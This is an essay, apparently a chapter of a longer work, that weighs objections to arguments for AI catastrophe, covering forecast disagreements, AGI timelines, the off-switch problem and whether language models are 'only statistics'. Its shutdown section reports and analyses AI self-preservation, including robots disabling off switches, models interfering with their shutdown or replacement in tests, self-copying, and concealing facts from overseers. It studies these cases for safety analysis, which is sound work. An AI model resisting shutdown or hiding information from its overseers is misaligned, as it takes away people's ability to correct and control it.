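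Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or well-being. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

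Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find events before 2030 that would settle the argument. In one of the best candidates, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But because sceptics thought it so unlikely, participants' forecasts implied that learning whether it had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe on average.

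These forecasts rested on different views of what counts as evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted predictions that need many things to happen in sequence. The concerned group pointed to the species that died out after humans arrived, and thought that human survival, rather than extinction, required many things to go right. The groups also trusted different people. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would become much less worried, while the median sceptic would not change their estimate.

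Readers discussed the dispute in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who can say that such a break has never happened before. Another answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign. That is a fair point, but those records mostly concern questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has shown that the same accuracy extends to questions about 2100.

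### How much disagreement survives

Nearly all of the disagreement among these 22 people persisted, but they were not typical. Rosenberg and colleagues had picked the sceptics from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The sceptics had already heard arguments for AI risk there and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, so the group excluded anyone those arguments had easily persuaded. Most of the sceptics were also expert forecasters, not machine learning researchers, so the result doesn't tell us how many of Field's respondents would change their minds after 80 hours.

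This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Unfamiliarity therefore plausibly explains some weak replies, particularly from people who have never looked at the argument. It cannot explain all scepticism, because some people who can state the argument accurately still reject it. A better test would randomly assign some ordinary machine learning researchers to study the strongest arguments on both sides for several weeks, then compare their views with those of the other researchers months later.

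Even the remaining disagreement was less about step 6 than the estimates suggest. Several sceptics considered their own figures worryingly high. One called both a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying "too damn high" and saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

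## Does "it is decades away" answer the argument?

People who say that AGI is decades away usually accept step 1, that somebody will build it, but dispute step 6, that the risk deserves serious work now. Someone who thinks AGI will never come rejects step 1. Field classed "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% of his respondents accepted, as an objection about priorities rather than a technical one.

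"It is decades away" justifies putting off work on AI risk only if the work will take less time than remains, a premise that speakers can easily leave out. A town that expects a great flood in thirty years doesn't need to fill sandbags yet, because filling them takes an afternoon. If it needs a barrier that takes twenty-five years to plan and build, it should start within five years, and sooner if the flood might come early.

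### The lead-time calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the median forecast puts AGI 24 years away, but there is a 15% chance that it arrives within ten years. Suppose also that adequate safeguards take ten years to build. Even if people start today, there is a 15% chance that AGI arrives before they finish. For step 6, that 15% matters far more than the 24-year median.

If people wait ten years and then start, they finish in year 20, and the chance of being too late rises to 40%. If T is the number of years until AGI, L the number of years preparation takes and D the delay before anyone starts, the chance of being too late is P(T < D + L). Someone who thinks L is one year can reasonably wait a long time while monitoring progress, but someone with the same forecast for AGI who thinks L is twenty years can't.

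Being too late leads to catastrophe only if steps 2 to 5 also hold. If AGI without adequate safeguards had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the ten-year delay would add 25 percentage points to the chance of being late but only 2.5 points to the chance of catastrophe.

Real forecasts can also put the median date decades away while giving some chance of a much earlier one. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, reported its 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Participants gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. Quoting only the 2047 date leaves out the 10% chance that this would happen within about four years of the survey.

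### Could early work be wasted?

The best case for waiting is that AGI is far off and nobody knows how it will work. Safeguards that people design today may not fit it, and researchers who start later can study something closer to the real system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a critic who asks how anyone can "constructively define something" that we cannot yet conceive of.

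The invented numbers show how strong this objection can be. Starting now instead of in ten years helps only if AGI arrives between year 10 and year 20, because nobody would be ready before year 10, and the people who waited would also be ready after year 20. AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in that window. If today's work has a one in five chance of fitting the eventual design, starting early has a 5% chance of making the difference. If the chance of a fit is one in fifty, that figure drops to 0.5%, and the money might well do more good elsewhere.

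Many researchers doubt that current methods will be enough for AGI, but a breakthrough could still come soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. In it, 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The sample is small, but at least 18% of respondents must have held both views.

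AI's history gives sceptics another good reason to distrust predictions of rapid progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But bad forecasts are a reason to widen the range of possible dates in both directions, not to be confident of a late one. Researchers have also underestimated the pace of progress. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio admits that before ChatGPT he and most of his colleagues did not expect its level of ability for decades.

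### Bengio's reply

Bengio disputes the premise that preparation is quick. He points out that nobody knows when AGI will emerge, while legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. Focusing on institutions also partly answers the worry about wasted work, because a regulator with trained staff, or a duty to report serious accidents, could be useful for many kinds of AI system, whereas a technical method for controlling one design might be useless for another.

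The history of nuclear weapons gives some support for the long lead time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bombs. The world survived those years, though with some luck, so a late treaty need not lead to disaster.

Bengio's reply is weaker where it relies on uncertainty alone. He says that, with so much at stake, we should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. But we don't know when most imaginary technologies will arrive, and we don't write treaties about all of them. To justify work now, he needs a reason to give early arrival more than a negligible probability. His reason is that AI abilities have risen steadily for decades and that some modest addition to current methods might be enough.

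A sceptic can answer that people should wait for clear signs that AGI is near, then act quickly. This is a sensible plan if the signs appear early enough to complete the preparations. At a July 2025 workshop on AI systems that do AI research, held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, experts disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. New data might not resolve the disagreement, because they made different assumptions about how AI research works. CSET concluded that a rapid acceleration could be hard to detect or rule out beforehand, and that preparation should begin now. The case for starting now is persuasive for work that takes years, but less so for anything a government could do in a month.

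### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

Stuart Russell uses an episode from nuclear physics against people who are sure that AGI is far away. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, each of those could strike another atom, and the growing process could release enormous amounts of energy.

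Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", one of the texts that Field gave his respondents, takes its title from Rutherford's remark. The story shows that there can be a short route to a technology even when the leading expert sees none, but it is very weak evidence of how often this happens. People still tell it because Rutherford was wrong, and they rarely retell the cases in which an eminent scientist dismissed an idea that then came to nothing. To learn how far to trust expert dismissals, one would need a list of them compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

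The story also makes events seem a little faster than they were. Szilard had his idea almost at once, but he didn't know which element would work. Chemists didn't discover until 1938 that uranium atoms could split. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark, and the bomb came three years later. Rutherford was also right about the method he had in mind, since bombarding atoms with protons used far more energy than it released.

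*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes another of Russell's comparisons, in which counting on AI progress to stall is like driving towards a cliff in the belief that "we're bound to run out of gas". This works against people who accept that the danger is ahead and only hope that progress will stall before we reach it. A researcher who thinks the danger is far off, and that finding a way to prevent it will take little time, can accept the comparison and still see no reason to stop working on AI.

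### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because forecasters have different milestones in mind. The most careful recent survey of a broad group is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts published a fourth survey of researchers in September 2026. The earliest dates in the table come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress.

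| Forecasters, and when they answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |
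| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey, asked about jobs | People could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2098 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
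| The same forecasters | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date is conditional, as is the superforecasters' slightly earlier date of 2047. If the 80% chance applies to everyone on the panel, the overall chance is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. That would still mean about a one-in-five chance within 13 years, even with a demanding definition and a median a generation away.

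The median date in AI Impacts' surveys for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the first survey in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The latest survey's date for automating every occupation is 2098, 56 years later, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Researchers can therefore quote either date, depending on whether they want a near or distant one. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

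The sample has problems too. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Their answers were more than 18 months old when published. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

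The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues relies heavily on a report by METR, whose staff investigated AI research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to this much AI-driven acceleration by November.

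The same forecasters had recently been wrong in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. Forecasts that move by years after one report are a poor basis for certainty about 2027, or for waiting until the experts agree that AGI is close.

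In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders cannot check an important part of the case.

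### A long timeline is still defensible

The best recent evidence for slower progress comes from work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about how their staff use AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

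A large gap today doesn't by itself mean that AGI is far off. Naam acknowledges that steady doubling would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. If task length doubled every four months, that would take a little over two years. His stronger claim is that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If that continues, dates in the 2040s or later are entirely reasonable. But this is only four months of data from one company, and METR's findings at Anthropic point the other way.

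Someone can also expect benchmark scores to keep rising quickly and still think AGI is distant. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about forecasters who doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI well. A new record score should make someone who expected scores to rise slowly reconsider their timeline, but someone who distrusts the benchmark need not do so.

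No forecaster has a good enough record to settle when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. The review doesn't rule out AGI before 2030 or show that it will arrive by then.

### A forecast or a brush-off

"It is decades away" becomes a serious answer to step 6 when the speaker adds a probability, a range of dates and an estimate of how long preparation would take. A comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars includes none of these. A researcher might instead say that AGI has a 3% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2070, and that three years would be enough to prepare because regulators could adapt their existing rules for aircraft software. Any of these claims may be wrong, but each is specific enough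 to dispute.

A sceptical forecast can be precise. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, defining the term so that events could prove the prediction right or wrong. It also described the progress that would have to happen along the way for the prediction to be likely. The estimate predates METR's report on Anthropic, but anyone can compare the progress it described with what has happened since.

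People who warn of the risk should give the same details. "AGI is coming in 2027" is no better than "it is decades away" if the speaker gives no probability and no definition. Lifland and colleagues give both, and state that their dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than we would have if AGI arrived in 2027, or if it fails when AGI takes longer.

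## Can we just turn it off?

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall in *The Off-Switch Game*. About a third of Field's respondents still agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. This objection disputes step 4, that an AI system would have reason to resist correction, and step 5, that people may fail to notice or stop it in time.

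The reply combines three claims: the system will have no reason to interfere when people try to turn it off, people will notice in time that they need to, and they will be able and willing to do it. These claims support one another. If a system never resists, slow and clumsy supervision may be good enough, but if it does resist, people have to notice sooner and act more forcefully.

### LeCun, Russell and the coffee

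In a 2019 Scientific American essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador defended the claim that the system will not mind being turned off. They argued that animals have a drive to survive because natural selection favoured ancestors that had one, and that AI systems can be intelligent without one because they never went through natural selection. They compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent but live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

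LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where other researchers argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces those comments. Stuart Russell described a toy problem in which a robot earns a reward only by fetching coffee. A person has a small chance of switching the robot off first, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though it has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee".

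Russell's example shows that evolution is only one possible source of self-preservation. A machine can also have a reason to stay on because it has a job to finish. LeCun said he understood this perfectly well, and gave five reasons not to worry:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on, and you can turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
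3. They would have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding safeguards later.
4. Even the most intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the rogue one, would win every time if it had similar computing power.

These reasons address the risk argument much better than the essay did. LeCun's point about finished tasks is a good one for jobs that end quickly. But people may want to stop the robot before it has brought the coffee, and some of the most valuable jobs, such as running a company, have no natural end. *The Shutdown Problem* proves a related result, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button. So LeCun's point is weakest for long-term planners, which are the agents that worry people most.

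The two points about safeguards move the dispute from step 4 to step 3, because they assume that designers can work out which safeguards to write. Yoshua Bengio, trying to summarise the thread fairly, said that the whole dispute depended on whether people could solve this problem. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not.

Facebook once built its platform to maximise clicks, and later stopped doing so. LeCun saw this as an ordinary example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell replied that nobody at Facebook had been stupid, and yet they had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, but Facebook's software did nothing to stop its engineers from changing it, so we can learn little from this example about a system that would resist being changed.

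LeCun's guard machine would need the right goals too. Bengio took this to be part of Russell's worry about arming robots against other robots. LeCun answered that the guards would be more like police, with authority over AI systems and not over people. That role limits what the guards are supposed to do, but it assumes designers can make a powerful machine keep to its limits, which is the point in dispute. LeCun also gave no evidence that the guards would win every time.

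### How strong is the reason to resist?

Zador found a real weakness in the coffee example. A robot that attacks people risks them fighting back, so attacking them is rarely its best plan. Russell answered that he had only said what was optimal in the problem as he defined it. He added that it would also be a failure if a robot found a harmless way to stop anyone from ever switching it off.

Both answers are fair, but the first is a large concession. In Russell's toy problem, resisting has no downside for the robot. Suppose the coffee is worth 100 points and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. Removing that chance is worth one point. If disabling the switch would lose the robot two points through time, effort or risk, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains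 that nobody in the thread realised they should be debating how likely seeking power is to be the best plan.

The best philosophical support for "it will not mind" comes from Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*. Like Thorstad, he points out that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing, though his reason is that pursuing it may require giving up too much. He then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are picked at random, and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. However, he finds that such an agent would lean towards keeping its present desires and towards actions that leave it more choices later.

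An agent that is indifferent to shutdown might still object to a change in its goals, which matters for LeCun's plan to add safeguards afterwards. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that a rational agent must preserve its goals.

Gallow's result depends on an AI's desires being random, and nobody builds AI systems that way. He grants that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that shutting a system down before it finishes makes it less likely to achieve any goal that takes time. That gives almost any working system some reason to stay on. But Clark admits that knowing the direction of the reason without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

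In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth". But in many situations, we can't tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, so the claim may predict little. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, we can learn little about how a much more powerful system would behave from one that could not possibly win a struggle with its operators.

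### The off-switch game

Russell's own answer to the problem is to build machines differently. He, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game between a robot and a human to study whether a machine could have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is not sure what that is. It has one action in mind, which might help her or harm her. It moves first, and has three options:

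- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

The human knows how good or bad the action would be for her. If she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when it would help and switches the robot off when it would do harm. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm her.

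Suppose the robot believes there is a 90% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −10.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) | 8 |
| Defers to a human who is always right | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Defers to a human who errs 20% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−10) | 7 |

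In the last row, the human blocks a fifth of the good actions and allows a fifth of the bad ones. A robot that maximises expected value would defer to the perfect human but bypass the one who makes mistakes, even though its only goal is to do what is best for her.

If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth 9 − 10e. That is more than the 8 the robot gets by acting without asking only if she is wrong less than 10% of the time, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot has a reason to defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 99% sure needs a human who errs less than 1% of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and expects a worse result if the human can make mistakes.

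The robot therefore defers only if it is uncertain and trusts its overseer enough. Higher stakes can make it more willing to defer. If the bad outcome were worth −50 instead of −10, acting at once would be worth 4, and deferring to the human who errs 20% of the time would be worth 6.2.

The flat 20% error rate is a simplification. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to cover any pattern of human error. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes it safer to defer to her. They also point out that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But the off switch is meant to guard against a machine whose overconfidence leads it to treat adults like that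 toddler.

### Where the game breaks down

Making a machine uncertain does not guarantee that it will defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking straight away is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because asking adds so little, Rob should book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer will not reflect what she really wants. People mishear each other, lie, and fool themselves about what they want, so the chance could easily exceed 1.2%.

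Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned to machines that are uncertain about what people want because the right goals are so hard to write down. Neth argues that if the answers a machine gets can mislead it, designers have to give it the right initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard.

Differences in knowledge cause trouble even if the human never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. Code for the new system is worth 5 on the new system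 and −5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer.

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only when she has the new system, and the average result is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, which gives an average of 1.75. The two want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational, but under the best plan the assistant still runs some code without asking her. The problem disappears if one of them can share all its information with the other. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information makes the machine defer less.

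The off-switch game still turns "it will not mind" into a proposal researchers can test and improve, but it does not describe the AI systems people use today. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value, let alone to carefully chosen uncertainty about what people want.

### What people can switch off today

The best case for the reply is practical. Today's largest AI systems run in data centres that people own, staff and supply with electricity. Developers have also halted training runs more than once in 2026. A program that has no information about shutdown, or no means of preventing it, will stop when its operators stop it, whatever its goal. LeCun's point about physical vulnerability is strong here, because even an intelligent system cannot run without power.

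This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is already beyond human control. It is weaker against the six steps, which concern more capable systems that know about the switch and can act to prevent its use. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some models would interfere with their own shutdown or replacement. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objects that, in a prominent example, the scenario steered the model towards doing so.

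### Copies, dependence and late detection

Switching off one data centre stops a system only if it isn't running anywhere else. Clark quotes a warning by Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on instrumental convergence, that even a chess-playing robot might "break into other machines and make copies of itself" unless its designers took special precautions. People make copies too, and a developer that publishes a model's files cannot recall the ones others have downloaded. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where a copy can run, but somebody has to monitor and enforce that limit.

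Economic dependence on a system makes people less willing to switch it off, even when they can. In the 2019 thread, Russell said that Facebook's platform runs inside a company designed to maximise profit, which "means we cannot switch it off". This is literally false, since Facebook's engineers could have switched it off that afternoon, but he was right that a company will hesitate to turn off its main source of income. He also cited fossil fuels, which people still burn despite having known about the damage for decades. A government might readily cut the power to a misbehaving AI in a laboratory but hesitate for weeks if the same system ran the country's payments.

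A system with harmless goals could also take advantage of this. Clark argues that an agent that cares about human welfare would have no reason to kill anyone, but might still have a reason to make sure nobody uses the switch. It could make itself indispensable or win over the few people in charge of it. This argument applies only to an agent that sees no value in letting people correct it, and nobody knows how common such agents would be. Dependence could also arise without any scheming, if companies and governments hand over one useful job after another.

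An off switch also helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. Bengio warned in the thread that as systems become more powerful, they can more easily exploit mistakes in their goals, and each mistake does more harm, which leaves little time to react. The CEO AI in Gates's interviews left inconvenient facts out of its memos, so its managers did not know they should turn it off, and it never had to tamper with the switch. Shutting a system down can prevent further harm, but it cannot undo irreversible harm the system has already done.

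### Pulling the plug as an argument

"It did not evolve, so it has no survival instinct" is a reason to doubt step 4, but it rules out only one possible cause of resistance and does not address the one Russell describes. Zador's point that resisting can do a machine more harm than good is much better, because it answers Russell's argument directly. A proposal to build machines that are unsure what we want also answers it directly, as long as the speaker admits that nobody has yet made this work reliably.

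"Nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards" assumes that designers know which safeguards will work, an assumption disputed in step 3. "We would just pull the plug" assumes that people will notice in time, be able to reach every copy, and accept losing the system. All of that may be true of a particular system. A data centre operator could support the claim by naming who would give the shutdown order, what would prompt it, and which services would stop.

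Russell's line about the coffee needs support too. It shows that a machine with a job to do has some reason to avoid shutdown, but not that this reason would outweigh the drawbacks of resisting. Anyone who treats it as proof that advanced AI will fight its operators is also assuming the point in dispute.

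## Does it matter that models are only statistics?

People who say "models are only statistics" think that today's methods will not produce highly capable AI (step 1), or that the result will not act as an agent with goals (step 2). By contrast, someone who says "we can just turn it off" accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that there will be a capable machine.

The phrase "only statistics" has a basis in how language models are trained. In the first stage, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the numbers to increase the likelihood of the kinds of answers that scored well.

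The dispute is over the word "only", which can mean several things.

| What the speaker may mean | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| The models don't understand anything | Step 1, if highly capable AI would have to understand |
| They can't generalise beyond their training data | Step 1, because unfamiliar problems would defeat them |
| They have no goals | Step 2 |
| They are not conscious | No step |

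None of the six steps mentions consciousness, and the CEO AI in Gates's interviews could leave facts out of its memos without being conscious. Bengio adds that nobody understands consciousness well, and that AGI may not need it. Someone who thinks high ability requires consciousness can object to step 1, but has to defend that requirement. Whether models are conscious is a separate question that matters a great deal for how people should treat them.

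### What a mechanism rules out

"It just predicts the next word" describes how a model produces its output, not how good the output can be. If a text ends with a long multiplication and an equals sign, the next digits are the answer, and a system can predict them reliably for numbers it hasn't seen only if it does something equivalent to multiplying. Predicting text well can therefore require many of the abilities that people used to write it, though training won't necessarily produce them.

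To show that being "only statistics" limits what models can do, the speaker needs the further premise that no statistical system can do some particular thing that step 1 or step 2 requires. Similarly, we can't work out how much weight a bridge will carry from knowing only that it is made of steel. If someone adds that this grade of steel buckles under forty tonnes, an engineer can check that claim.

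### Stochastic parrots

One such premise concerns meaning. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, while a model's training text contains only the forms. They concluded that the model strings words together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. They added that readers find the result coherent because people automatically look for an intention behind language. They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on those clues.

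Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote about systems such as GPT-3 and were mainly concerned with bias, costs and misdirected research. They recognised that a system without understanding can still do harm, citing a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Anyone who uses their argument against step 1 has to add that a system without access to meaning cannot do demanding work.

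The claim about training data is also out of date. Developers now train models on images too, and reward them for code that runs and for correct calculations, so part of the training depends on facts outside the text. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, a model's output may still lack meaning, but the model could be extremely capable anyway.

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented a possible final word before starting the second line, and suppressing that representation changed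 the line.

These results are hard to explain if the model only stitches familiar phrases together. They are also narrow. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and planning a line of verse is far easier than planning a year's work.

### LeCun's compounding errors

LeCun's argument is more precise. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each word a model produces has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n words is correct is then

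P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 500-word answer about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling these models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on assumptions that Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, sets out. The chance of an error has to be the same at every word, errors have to be independent of one another, and the model must never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

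Allowing for recovery changes the result greatly. Suppose a model still has a 1% chance of going wrong at each word, but after going wrong it has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each later word. By word 500, the chance that it is on track is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that models do recover when they reason in writing, because they can write a wrong estimate and then revise it.

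LeCun could answer that e should count only the errors a model never fixes. The formula would then hold, but 1% may be far too high a value for e. If e is 0.01%, a 500-word answer stays correct 95% of the time.

Some words also matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that only about 9% of the words in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. If 45 words out of 500 can ruin an answer and each has a 1% chance of doing so, the answer has a 64% chance of not being ruined. But errors may well be more common at those words, and at 5% each the chance falls to 10%. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all these quantities together.

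### Do errors compound in practice?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then told them which numbers to look up and add to a running total. Models that had to answer without first reasoning did worse than a constant error rate would predict. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes later. Even the best model in one experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

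Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that LeCun's formula is partly encouraging for developers. A system that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. The gain of less than one percentage point would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long.

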